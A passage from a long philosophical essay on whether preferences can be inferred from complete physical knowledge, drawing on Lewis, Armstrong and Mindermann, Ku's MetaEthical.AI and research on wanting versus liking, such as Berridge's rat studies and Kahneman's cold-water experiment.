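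According to Lewis's principle of charity, we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, by our standards. If Karl has had misleading evidence all his life, we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made in his place. Lewis suggested we should assume that Karl roughly shares our way of learning from evidence and our basic values, so that differences in evidence and belief account for most of the differences between his desires and ours. The match is only rough because upbringing also shapes tastes, and Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

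These principles would rule out some of the odd descriptions of Sam, who takes chocolate over spinach every evening. Rationalisation counts against the description in which Sam hates chocolate and reliably picks the worse food. The description in which Sam has a reflex and no goal passes the mathematical test, because all choices tie for best when nothing matters to the chooser. But in that description Sam has no reason to take the chocolate, and he lacks the basic values we should expect in a human being under the principle of charity.

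Armstrong and Mindermann would call both principles normative assumptions, and they would be right that nobody can infer them from watching Sam. Lewis would answer that anyone who asks what Sam wants already assumes them, because they are part of what "want" means.

### Defining a desire by its causal role

Lewis thought that commonsense psychology defines mental words such as "desire" by the typical causes and effects of the states they name, and that it also claims people have those states. To make the definitions explicit, he proposed writing all the platitudes of commonsense psychology as one long sentence and replacing every mental word with a variable. For example, the platitude that injury typically causes pain, and that pain typically makes people wince and avoid whatever hurt them, becomes "injury typically causes x, and x typically makes people wince and avoid whatever hurt them".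 Pain is then defined as whatever state has those causes and effects.

Beliefs and desires guide action only together, as Ruth's do when she reaches for the blue pot, so the sentence needs many variables at once. The observer therefore has to look for a whole system of brain states whose causal relations match the ones in the sentence. If no system matches exactly, the words refer to the states in the closest one, provided it is close enough.

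Lewis later decided that he had been wrong to consider Karl apart from other people. In postscripts published in *Philosophical Papers* (Lewis 1983), he compared Karl to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In a normal 58C, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. A faulty 58C might be in the same state but unable to use the number as other 58Cs do. We would still say that it has the number in register 17, because that state stores the number in calculators of its kind. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in a state that makes most people pursue fame, even if it never makes him pursue it.

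This revision allows a more precise answer to Armstrong's suggestion that people might be trying to avoid happiness and failing, which Veedrac had no argument to rule out. On Lewis's account, this can't be true of humans in general, because a state that normally leads people to happiness is not a desire to avoid it. But it could be true of one unusual person. If Sam's brain were in the state that makes other people seek spinach, and a fault made that state send Sam to the chocolate, then Sam would want spinach but choose chocolate. The observer could discover this by comparing Sam's brain with other people's brains, but not from Sam's behaviour.

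On this view, what Karl wants depends partly on other people. Lewis admitted that this conflicts with the natural thought that Karl's desires depend only on him. He considered it a fair compromise, since exceptions like the faulty calculator have to be rare.

### Why beliefs and desires are hard to separate

If Karl carries an umbrella, he may think rain is likely and mind it a little, or think it is unlikely and mind it a lot. His choice depends on how probable he thinks rain is multiplied by how undesirable he finds it, and different pairs of numbers can have the same product.

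Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis drew on in 1974, makes the problem precise. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank pieces of news by how welcome each would be. Suppose that tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. Here are two descriptions of Karl, as a sun-lover and as a rain-hater:

| Weather | Sun-lover: probability | Sun-lover: desirability | Rain-hater: probability | Rain-hater: desirability | Product for both |
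|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Cloudy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rainy | 0.3 | −4 | 0.2 | −6 | −1.2 |

The sun-lover thinks rain is more likely than sun, and the rain-hater thinks the opposite. They also differ in how strongly they feel about sun and rain. Yet they rank all news about the weather in the same order.

Some news only narrows the possibilities. Its desirability is the average desirability of the possibilities that remain, weighted by their probabilities. "It won't be sunny" is worth −1.2 divided by 0.8, or −1.5, to the sun-lover and −1.2 divided by 0.7, or about −1.7, to the rain-hater. "It won't rain" is worth about 1.7 to the sun-lover and 1.5 to the rain-hater. "It won't be cloudy" is worth 0 to both, the same as "it will be cloudy". So both rank "sunny" first, then "not rainy", then "cloudy" level with "not cloudy", then "not sunny", and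 "rainy" last.

The sun-lover becomes the rain-hater if we multiply the probability of each possibility by 1 + u/12, where u is the sun-lover's desirability for it, and divide the desirability by the same amount. For sunshine, this turns 0.2 and 6 into 0.3 and 4. The products stay the same, and so does the ranking of the news. The recipe works for any number of possibilities if their probability-weighted average desirability is zero, as it is here. Other numbers can replace 12, as long as no probability becomes zero or negative.

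A bet can separate Karl's beliefs from his desires only if we already assume something about his desires. Suppose we offer him a choice between £10 if it is sunny and £10 if it rains. We can be sure he will pick the weather he thinks is more likely only if we assume that £10 is worth as much to him on a sunny day as on a rainy one.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help Karl. Suppose a helper can send him on holiday to a town that is sure to be cloudy or to a changeable one, where the helper knows sun and rain are equally likely. The cloudy town is worth 0 on either description. The changeable town is worth 1 on average if Karl is a sun-lover and −1 if he is a rain-hater. The helper should therefore pick the changeable town if Karl is a sun-lover and the cloudy one if he is a rain-hater, although both descriptions fit everything Karl prefers.

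Still, Karl prefers sun to cloud and cloud to rain under both descriptions. The recipe starts from this ranking and shows that it does not determine what he expects or how strongly he feels. This problem is narrower than the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised, since the reward functions that fit Sam's behaviour differ even in which food they imply Sam prefers.

### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

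The narrower problem is serious for Lewis, who wanted to derive the whole of Karl's mind. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) used it to argue against him in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*. They assumed that there is a fact about what a person, Karla, believes and desires, and asked whether an observer could deduce it from the physical facts and the kind of principle Lewis used. They thought the best hope was a representation theorem, which proves that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, some assignment of probabilities and desirabilities reproduces those preferences. The observer would find out Karla's preferences from her behaviour and use the theorem to calculate her beliefs and desires.

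Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argued that every existing theorem fails in at least one of three ways:

- **Underdetermination.** Jeffrey's theorem leaves too many answers. Karla might consider two hopeful possibilities: that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen in December and she will have a successful career. There may well be a fact about which she thinks likelier, but her preferences fit either answer. The problem goes away if there is no limit to how good things can get for her, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubted that people's preferences are like that.
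- **Inapplicability.** Leonard Savage's theorem gives unique probabilities, but only for someone with preferences about impossible acts. For every outcome, there has to be an act that would bring it about whatever else happened. Later work reduced the requirement to two such acts, which is still too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she needs a preference about an act with the same result whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. If having beliefs required such preferences, nobody would have any.
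- **Inaccessibility.** Other theorems need information that the observer can't get from physics. James Joyce's approach takes it as given which of two things Karla thinks likelier, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out. Richard Bradley's theorem uses preferences between "if" statements. Karla might rather learn that if dinner is chicken there will be white wine than that if it is beef there will be beer. An observer can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but no menu offers a choice between the two ifs.

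Hattiangadi and Stefánsson thought it unlikely that anyone would find a better theorem. The conditions that ordinary people meet are too weak to determine a single set of beliefs and desires, and the known ways of strengthening those conditions either exclude ordinary people or assume facts about their minds.

### Elliott's defence of Lewis

In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) replied to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson that Lewis never held the view they attacked. Their observer works out preferences from choices, then beliefs and desires from those preferences. Elliott traced the second step to mid-twentieth-century behaviourists and argued that neither step fits Lewis's functionalism.

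One of Elliott's examples shows that choices are a poor guide to preferences unless the observer also follows what the person learns. Karl is cycling along a path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in the same lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist swerve than stop. If choices revealed preferences, Karl would carry on whenever he couldn't change lanes. But finding out that he can't change lanes may lead him to think that the other cyclist can't either. He then stops, although he preferred carrying on before he found out.

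According to Elliott, Lewis wanted to know how Karl's inner states would change, and how he would act, after every possible course of experience. This gives the observer more evidence. Suppose Karl has just read a forecast that gives sun a 20 per cent chance and rain 30 per cent, and his brain has responded as the brains of people who trust forecasts normally do. That favours describing him as a sun-lover, since describing him as a rain-hater would mean he had the odds reversed.

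Hattiangadi and Stefánsson had already argued that, to use the forecast, the observer must know how Karl understood it and what he believed beforehand, which are facts about his mind. Elliott replied that the observer doesn't need to know any mental fact first. Lewis defined experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions together, by their places in a single causal network that runs from light and sound to movement. The observer can therefore solve for all of them at once, like simultaneous equations.

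Elliott also replied to the charge that the theory fits nobody. Savage's impossible acts help to prove a theorem, but Karl can choose roughly as decision theory describes without meeting every condition of the theorem. Lewis thought that in commonsense psychology we expect people to be only roughly rational, and that people know how often they fall short of the ideal.

Elliott shows that the trilemma fails, at least as an argument against Lewis. But it doesn't follow that the observer would find a single answer. Lewis thought that causal roles alone leave people's beliefs and desires badly underdetermined. J. Robert G. Williams has described "bubble" interpretations, on which a person hardly believes in anything outside their immediate surroundings and doesn't care what happens beyond them. Something other than causal roles may be needed to rule out such interpretations.

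### Natural properties and unintelligible cravings

Lewis added what he called principles of humanity to exclude such descriptions. These principles limit what a person can sensibly believe or desire. Some concern basic desires, and Elliott quotes a 1994 remark that a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Karl might want the mud for a pot plant, but we shouldn't interpret him as wanting it for its own sake if another interpretation works equally well.

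Another limit comes from natural properties, which Lewis introduced in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). These are properties that mark real similarities between things, rather than arbitrary combinations. *Naturalness*, by Dorr and Hawthorne, gives the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would count as much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis used the distinction to rule out bizarre desires. Someone might claim that Karl wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. If Karl was born on a Tuesday and knows it, this desire would lead him to act just as an ordinary wish for a long life would. Lewis would reject it because its content is an arbitrary combination.

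Naturalness can't separate the sun-lover from the rain-hater, because the desires in both descriptions are about sun, cloud and rain. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson made this point about rival sets of probabilities in general. The ban on attributing a craving for mud raises a different worry. A craving can be unintelligible to us without being impossible, so it is unclear why a limit on what we find intelligible should be a fact about Karl.

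Elliott compares the principles of humanity to the choice of a unit and a zero point for a temperature scale, which the physical facts leave open. The comparison is helpful, but it somewhat weakens Lewis's case. We can call the temperature of a boiling kettle 100 or 212, but two interpretations that disagree about whether Karl craves mud differ in more than their units. If the principles only settled choices of scale, we could learn nothing about Karl from them. Lewis needs them to be part of the meaning of "desire", so that a creature with enough unintelligible cravings would not have desires at all. That is easier to believe of a creature whose every craving is bizarre than of a person with one strange taste.

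### Do the parts of a brain come with labels?

Functionalists can also point out that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem uses only a person's policy. A brain has parts, and some ways of dividing Sam into a planner and a reward function may match those parts better than others. If Sam's brain compares the two foods before he reaches for one, the reflex description is wrong about how he works, even though it predicts every choice.

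Armstrong took up this reply in *Learning human preferences*. He imagined a diagram of an agent's workings, with one box for beliefs, one for preferences and one for selecting actions, and arrows showing how they affect each other. Complete physical knowledge gives the observer the boxes and arrows, but not the names on the boxes. We can swap the names "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram's shape.

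The observer also has to decide where the boxes for beliefs, preferences and action selection begin and end. Armstrong pointed out that one could shrink the beliefs and preferences until they only pass information along, and count everything else in the brain as action selection. This brings back the reflex description. It is also simpler than a sensible division because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between the parts, so favouring simple labellings makes the problem worse by steering the observer towards this one.

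Armstrong's remedy was to add "structural assumptions" about what beliefs and preferences are like. For instance, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, and a sudden change in them often goes with a personal crisis. With enough such assumptions, only something that is clearly a preference would fit the label.

These assumptions are much like Lewis's platitudes. Armstrong stressed that someone has to supply them, while Lewis thought they were already part of the meaning of the word "preference", and both can be right. An observer that knew every neuron but lacked our concept of a preference might never group brain states that way, just as it might never sort animals into pets and pests. Once it had the concept, it could search Ruth's brain for whatever fits. Armstrong left open what it would find. In his optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough to divide the brain into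 plausible parts. In his pessimistic one, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled that the observer couldn't separate them even with many examples.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much to worry. One argued that the division into goals and other parts might be useful to any observer. When hockey teams switch ends after the first period, someone who describes their aims separately from their skills only has to change which goal each team is attacking, while a description that mixes the two needs rewriting throughout. Another commenter wondered whether preferences are part of the agent at all, or something onlookers calculate from many parts, as statisticians calculate a town's average income from its residents' incomes.

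This second possibility would not trouble Lewis much. Elliott reports that Lewis preferred to treat a person's entire system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, and thought common sense gives little guidance on how that system divides into parts. Lewis needed the whole system to have the right causes and effects, whether or not preferences were a separate part of it.

### Ku's attempt to compute preferences from a brain

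In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), June Ku tried to turn this kind of functionalism into an explicit procedure with MetaEthical.AI, a computer program that specifies how an AI could derive an ethical goal from human brains. Ku assumed unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it, which is close to what our observer has. The program looks for the decision algorithm that a brain is carrying out, meaning its beliefs and preferences and the rules for updating and acting on them.

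An algorithm counts as a candidate only if it matches the brain's causal processes step by step. This requires a way of translating brain states into states of the algorithm such that letting the brain run and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then letting the algorithm run. This test is much stricter than predicting behaviour, because the algorithm has to get the intermediate steps right.

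Many algorithms may still pass, so Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, also from 2019, lists four criteria for choosing among them. The best algorithm gives a compressed description of how the brain changes from state to state. Its beliefs obey the laws of probability, and its actions serve its goals. It is also "ambitious", meaning that it explains as much as possible of what the brain does. The requirement that actions serve goals counts against the perverse description of Sam, and ambition counts against the reflex description. The obedient description, on which Sam wants only to do whatever he does, is harder to exclude because it makes all his actions serve his goals. To exclude it, the procedure would have to rely on compression and on the detailed match with his brain.

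Nobody can run the program on a real brain. Ku wrote it for an infinitely powerful computer, and it uses Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed exactly, though Ku thought an approximation would do. The program is useful here because it makes vague principles definite enough for others to examine. Critics can ask, for example, how much compression to give up for more rationality. Different weights on these criteria might lead the program to select different algorithms for the same brain, and Ku has not shown that all reasonable weights lead to the same one.

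In comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a reader raised a more basic doubt, that someone who could predict Ruth perfectly from physics would have no need to mention her wants. Ku says that attributing certain contents to a brain gives a better explanation, and the reader asked, "better explanation for whom?" In reply to an earlier version of this doubt, Ku said that physical states count as mental states when they play the right role, and that those mental states are real.

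On compression, Ku can add that a short description of Ruth's brain is short whether or not the observer needs it. But the fact that the observer can do without it shows that nothing in physics makes compression the right criterion. So Ku, like Lewis, has to argue that the criteria capture what we mean by a preference.

The same reader also pointed out that looking inside the head may not be enough. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes and opens or closes a switch. Whether the thermostat works to warm or cool the room depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that the simplest systems have goals only about their own sensory states, and that brains come to have goals about the outside world by reasoning about what causes those states. An observer who knows every physical fact would not be hindered by the wiring,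 because the observer can follow the wires out of the thermostat and the nerves out of Ruth's head.

### How much Lewis left open

Lewis did not expect a complete answer, since he accepted that the meanings of Karl's sentences do not fix the meaning of each word. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's best-known example, in which a speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. A translator could take the word to mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two are always present together. This kind of ambiguity about individual words matters little for preferences.

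Lewis also accepted that a person may fit none of the principles perfectly, and that several interpretations may be equally good compromises. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. If the best interpretations conflict, Lewis wrote in his postscripts, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. We can then credit him only with the attitudes that all those interpretations share or, more daringly, with every attitude that any of them assigns to him. It may also be unclear which group counts as Karl's kind, and different choices may lead to different answers about his attitudes.

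But Lewis denied that two conflicting interpretations of Karl's desires could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If somebody proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that a principle was missing. He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson thought it foolhardy to hope for the missing principle. A more cautious functionalist can drop the credo and accept that, if the interpretation on which Karl loves sun and the one on which he hates rain both satisfy every common-sense principle, there is no fact about which is correct.

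Such a functionalist can still claim that people have definite preferences wherever the best interpretations agree, and that an observer who knew all the physical facts and what we mean by "prefer" could find them. These preferences almost certainly include nearly everyone's preference for a happy life over one of agony, because any interpretation that reversed it for humans in general would violate both charity and rationalisation. They may not include a preference between tea and coffee for Ruth once her doctor has told her to give up coffee, because common sense expects a single preference to explain both what she orders and what she envies others for drinking.

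## What happens when choosing, wanting and liking come apart?

Ruth is not unusual in ordering one drink and envying people who have the other. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have found similar splits even in rats. They can make a rat eat more of a food without making it enjoy the food more, and they can make a rat unwilling to cross its cage for food it still enjoys.

### Rats that enjoy sugar but won't seek it

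Much of the evidence comes from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan. When they began, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. To test this, Berridge and Robinson needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal tried to get something, so they used facial reactions. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats react in much the same way. An experimenter can drip a taste into a rat's mouth through a tube and count its reactions on slow-motion video, even if the rat would never have fetched the food itself.

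Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected a nerve poison into the brains of 28 rats to destroy the neurons that supply dopamine to two regions involved in reward. They reported results for the 12 rats that refused all food throughout the tests and had to be tube-fed to survive. Three of them had lost more than 99 per cent of the dopamine in both regions. The 12 rats still reacted to sugar as positively as healthy rats did, and more positively to a strong solution than a weak one.

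An experiment by Berridge and Robinson suggests that the dopamine-depleted rats' faces still reflected an evaluation by the higher parts of the brain and weren't just reflexes. The researchers gave some of these rats a new sweet taste and then an injection that made them ill. After three such pairings the rats gaped at the taste, just as healthy rats did. Rats whose brainstem has been surgically cut off from the rest of the brain also make these faces, but they don't learn to gape at a taste paired with illness.

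Wanting can also increase without liking. When experimenters electrically stimulate the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region, rats eat avidly, but their reactions to sweet tastes become no more positive and, if anything, show more disgust. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with 70 per cent more dopamine than usual at the junctions between neurons. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine drives wanting, while liking depends on other circuits.

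Some of those circuits use opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals. The review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes experiments in which Peciña and Berridge injected an opioid drug at many points in one part of the rat brain. The drug tripled positive reactions to sugar at a "hotspot" of about one cubic millimetre and reduced them at a nearby "coldspot". But rats ate two to eight times as much as usual wherever the drug was injected, so those injected in the coldspot ate more of a food they apparently enjoyed less. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports another such pair of sites, where an opioid raised positive reactions to 173 per cent of their normal level at one and lowered them to 61 per cent at the other.

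### Where does choice belong?

Berridge and Robinson measure an animal's wanting by what it chooses, how much it eats and how hard it works. Mice that can't make dopamine complicate the use of choice as a measure. Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues (1999) report in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice* that these mice seem normal at birth but gradually stop moving and eating, and die at three weeks. Experimenters can keep them alive with a drug that briefly restores their dopamine. In *Reward without Dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) counted the mice's licks at different drinking spouts and found that they still preferred sugar. If an animal needs dopamine to want things, these mice chose sugar without wanting it.

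One explanation is that dopamine matters mainly when getting something takes effort. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) cites experiments in which changing an animal's dopamine changed how hard it would work for the better of two foods, but not which food it preferred when both were available without effort. If that is right, choosing between two things within reach and working for one of them are partly separate processes, and a behavioural theorist who treats both as signs of a single ranking will sometimes find that they give different rankings.

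Researchers disagree about which process a given behaviour measures. If an animal returns to a place where it once received a drug, Berridge and Robinson would count its approach as wanting, but *GLP-1 Analogues in the Neurobiology of Addiction* (2025), a review that relies on their theory, counts it as a marker of liking.

### A lever that suddenly became attractive

In the experiments so far, wanting did not match present enjoyment. It can also conflict with everything an animal has learned about how enjoyable something is. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with two metal levers. Sugar solution flowed into the rat's mouth whenever one lever slid out of the wall, and a solution about three times as salty as seawater whenever the other did. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from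 the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats went to it at once and sniffed and gnawed it, although they had always found salt this strong disgusting. They ignored a third lever that had never predicted anything, so the injections hadn't simply made them keen on levers in general.

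The experiment shows that the brain recalculates how strongly a thing attracts an animal, using what the thing is and what the body currently needs rather than a record of past pleasure. It doesn't show wanting without liking, because over 80 per cent of the rats licked their lips at the salt lever that day, and they reacted to the salt with apparent pleasure when it came.

A rat that becomes starved of salt may not revalue everything linked to salt at once. Mike Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which salt-starved rats didn't perform an action they had learned would bring salt until they had tasted salt in their new state and found it good. So a rat can be drawn to a signal for salt before it will work for the salt itself. Both responses look like wanting, but at that moment the rat shows only the first.

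### Do people's brains work the same way?

Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they had tried them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. They reported no pleasure or arousal from the dose, and it had no measurable effect on the heart or blood vessels. They preferred the cocaine in the behavioural sense, but they were not aware of liking or wanting it.

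Robinson and Berridge argue that people with addictions often come to want a drug more while liking it the same or less, because repeated use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to reminders of the drug. They also cite studies in which drugs or diets that lowered dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward but not how much they said they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as other people do.

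Experiments on healthy volunteers give less clear results. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 people a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers could earn sips of chocolate milk or gentle strokes on the forearm by squeezing a handle, and sensors recorded their smiling and frowning muscles. People on either drug squeezed less hard for milk, at about 75 per cent of their maximum compared with 80 per cent on placebo. The opioid blocker also seemed to weaken people's smiles at rewards they liked, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards.

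So effort, facial expressions and reports can each support a different conclusion about the same sip of milk. *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* also reports no significant effect of a dopamine blocker on wanting or of an opioid blocker on liking, though the experimenters hadn't measured either before giving the drugs, so differences between the groups could have hidden an effect. In *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity*, both kinds of blocker weakened people's responses to cues for rewards. In humans, then, a dopamine system for wanting and an opioid system for liking don't seem clearly separate.

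Critics have also challenged the theory on addiction, where it is supposed to be strongest. Some argue that it doesn't fit heroin, because in one study a dose gave users a euphoric high without any detectable rise in dopamine. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that these users had taken methadone only a day earlier, which may have masked the effect, and that brain scans are so insensitive to dopamine that a change of 8 or 9 per cent in the signal can reflect a fivefold rise. The heroin result supports their claim that pleasure doesn't depend on dopamine, since the users felt intense pleasure without a measurable rise. Their claim that dopamine drives the craving still rests mostly on evidence from animals and from other drugs. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*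 (2026) calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it neglects the processes that normally hold motivation back.

A different objection matters more for the observer. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) accepts that wanting and liking can separate, but argues that wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, and that the exceptions often involve disease or artificial interference with dopamine. If so, those exceptions might teach an observer little about ordinary preferences. But wanting and liking can diverge in a similar way in healthy people without any such interference.

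### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The students rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 with a dial. The average rating was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 over the extra 30 seconds.

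The students then had to choose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly dropped at the end, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial.

Kahneman and colleagues explained this by how people remember pain. When we look back on an unpleasant episode, we seem to average its worst and final moments and largely ignore how long it lasted. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer but still judged that it had caused less discomfort overall. That judgment must be wrong, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

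In the behavioural sense, the 22 students preferred the longer trial, because they chose it. But that conclusion depends on how the options are described. Revealed-preference theorists such as Johanna Thoma describe options as the chooser sees them, and most of these students saw the longer trial as the easier one. Under that description, they chose less discomfort over more. Kahneman and colleagues also doubted that any of them would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. Nobody tested this, but an observer who knows the students' full policies would know the answer. If the doubt is justified, the same students would choose the longer trial from memory but the shorter one with a hand in the water.

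The functional sense also gives two answers. One inner state, the evaluated memory, ranked the longer trial higher and steered the choice. But another state makes the students pull their hands out of cold water, and probably made one of them mutter that his choice didn't "seem to make much sense". Lewis's principle of rationalisation, which credits people with good reasons for what they do, favours counting this second state as the preference. On that reading, the students wanted less pain and were wrong about which trial would give it to them. This is the natural reading, and Kahneman and colleagues shared it when they called the choice a mistake. They relied on the rule that adding moments of misery to an experience makes it worse, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) gave the force of a logical principle.

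If a preference is a felt difference, which trial the students preferred depends on when they felt the difference. They felt less discomfort during the shorter trial, but in retrospect the longer one seemed less bad, which is also a felt difference. An observer who knew what every second of both trials felt like, and what remembering them felt like, would have all the facts about their experience but would still have to ask which of these feelings the word "prefer" refers to.

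The choice between these answers has practical consequences. Suppose a doctor could make a painful examination less unpleasant to remember by adding a few minutes of milder pain at the end. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but most who had been through both versions would probably choose to repeat the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that the question of which preference should count "may not have a straightforward answer".

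### Can people like something without feeling it?

Piotr Winkielman and Berridge concluded that people can have positive or negative reactions they don't feel, which is evidence against the view that liking must be felt. They and their colleagues flashed happy or angry faces at people too briefly for them to notice, and then offered them a drink. The faces affected how much people drank and how much they wanted the drink, but they noticed no change in their feelings.

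The evidence for this reading is weaker than the evidence that the faces had some effect. Drinking more is at least as good a sign of wanting as of liking, and Terry Robinson and Berridge themselves now cite the study as a case of unconscious wanting. People who reported no feeling may also have had a faint one that they failed to notice, or that had gone by the time anyone asked.

Later experiments raise a further doubt. In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* (2018), happy and angry faces again changed how much people consumed, but hiding the faces made no significant difference. People may have failed to notice the faces' influence rather than the faces themselves, and someone can have a feeling without noticing what caused it. Faces may also be a special case. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (2026), which accepts that some emotional reactions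 are unconscious, points out that people are highly practised at reading faces and perhaps evolved to respond to them. A smile could make someone more willing to approach whatever comes next without making them like it.

If unfelt liking exists, then even "liking" can mean two things, a brain process or a feeling, and the rats' lip-licking is direct evidence only of the brain process.

### Reading liking from a brain scan

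Brain imaging might help settle such cases if it could measure liking directly. It can detect pain quite well under laboratory conditions. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues trained a computer on brain scans of people who had a hot plate on their skin, and the resulting pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than nine times out of ten.

Brain scans can also show subjective value, but this isn't the same as pleasure. *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* (2019) reports that a region called the ventral striatum represents value in a common way for things people buy to enjoy, such as chocolate, and things they buy because they are useful, such as a microwave. Someone who read a high value from this region couldn't tell from it whether the person expected any pleasure.

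To find out whether a signal tracks pain or pleasure, researchers compare it with what people say, what they choose, how their faces move or how hot the plate on their skin was. They have no separate measure of the feeling itself, which becomes a problem when these measures disagree. Matthias Zunhammer and colleagues (2018) pooled scans of about 600 people from studies of placebo painkillers and found that the placebos clearly lowered people's pain ratings but hardly changed Wager's pattern. We can't tell from the scans alone whether people felt less pain and the pattern didn't reflect it, or felt nearly the same pain and rated it lower.

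The observer at the second step knows what every neuron is doing, so it would know exactly how a placebo changes the brain. But even with better data, it could not tell which of those changes is a change in liking unless it already had a reason to connect one of them with the word "liking".

### Is there one process that deserves the name?

An observer that studied Ruth's brain would therefore find mechanisms that exist however anyone interprets them. One makes coffee attractive when she smells it, another makes it pleasant when she tastes it, and others store how good it was last time or weigh it against her doctor's advice. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* (2026) divides reward along similar lines, into remembered value, attraction to cues, pleasure on receipt and the updating of expectations. Armstrong worried that the parts in a diagram of the brain come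 without labels, but the difficulty here is that several parts could reasonably be labelled "preference".

Conflicts between the mechanisms behind choosing, wanting and liking create a dilemma for the functional sense of preference. If the role of a preference includes everything common sense expects of it, no state fills that role when the mechanisms conflict. If the role is narrower, someone has to decide what to leave out, and that looks like a decision about how to use the word "preference".

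In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) looked for a definition of human values that a machine could use. He rejected choice as a guide, partly because of a game in which young children get the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray even though they understand the rule, but it would be wrong to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala chose to focus on liking rather than wanting because wanting without liking reminded him of unwelcome compulsions. He called this a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. The intuition is sensible, but it did not come from the neuroscience.

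In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued that desire lies in the brain's reward system. To desire tea is for one's brain to treat tea as a reward, which means using the thought or perception of tea to drive the kind of learning that strengthens whatever led to the reward. We recognise desire because it moves us to act and because we are pleased when we get what we desire, but Schroeder thought these are only its usual effects, so we don't have to choose which of them defines it. Doctors similarly once recognised tuberculosis by its cough and fever, but after they discovered the bacterium that normally causes both, they could say that some infected people had no cough. On his view, the learning system is a natural kind, a real grouping in nature like gold or a species, and an observer could discover it without studying how we talk about desire.

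The reply has a good deal in its favour. If wanting normally follows how rewarding a thing is, as the 2025 review argues, we would expect wanting and liking to share a source. When they separate, that source could still be present without one of its usual effects, as an infection can be present without a cough. The reply also gives the observer something definite to look for, namely the shared source.

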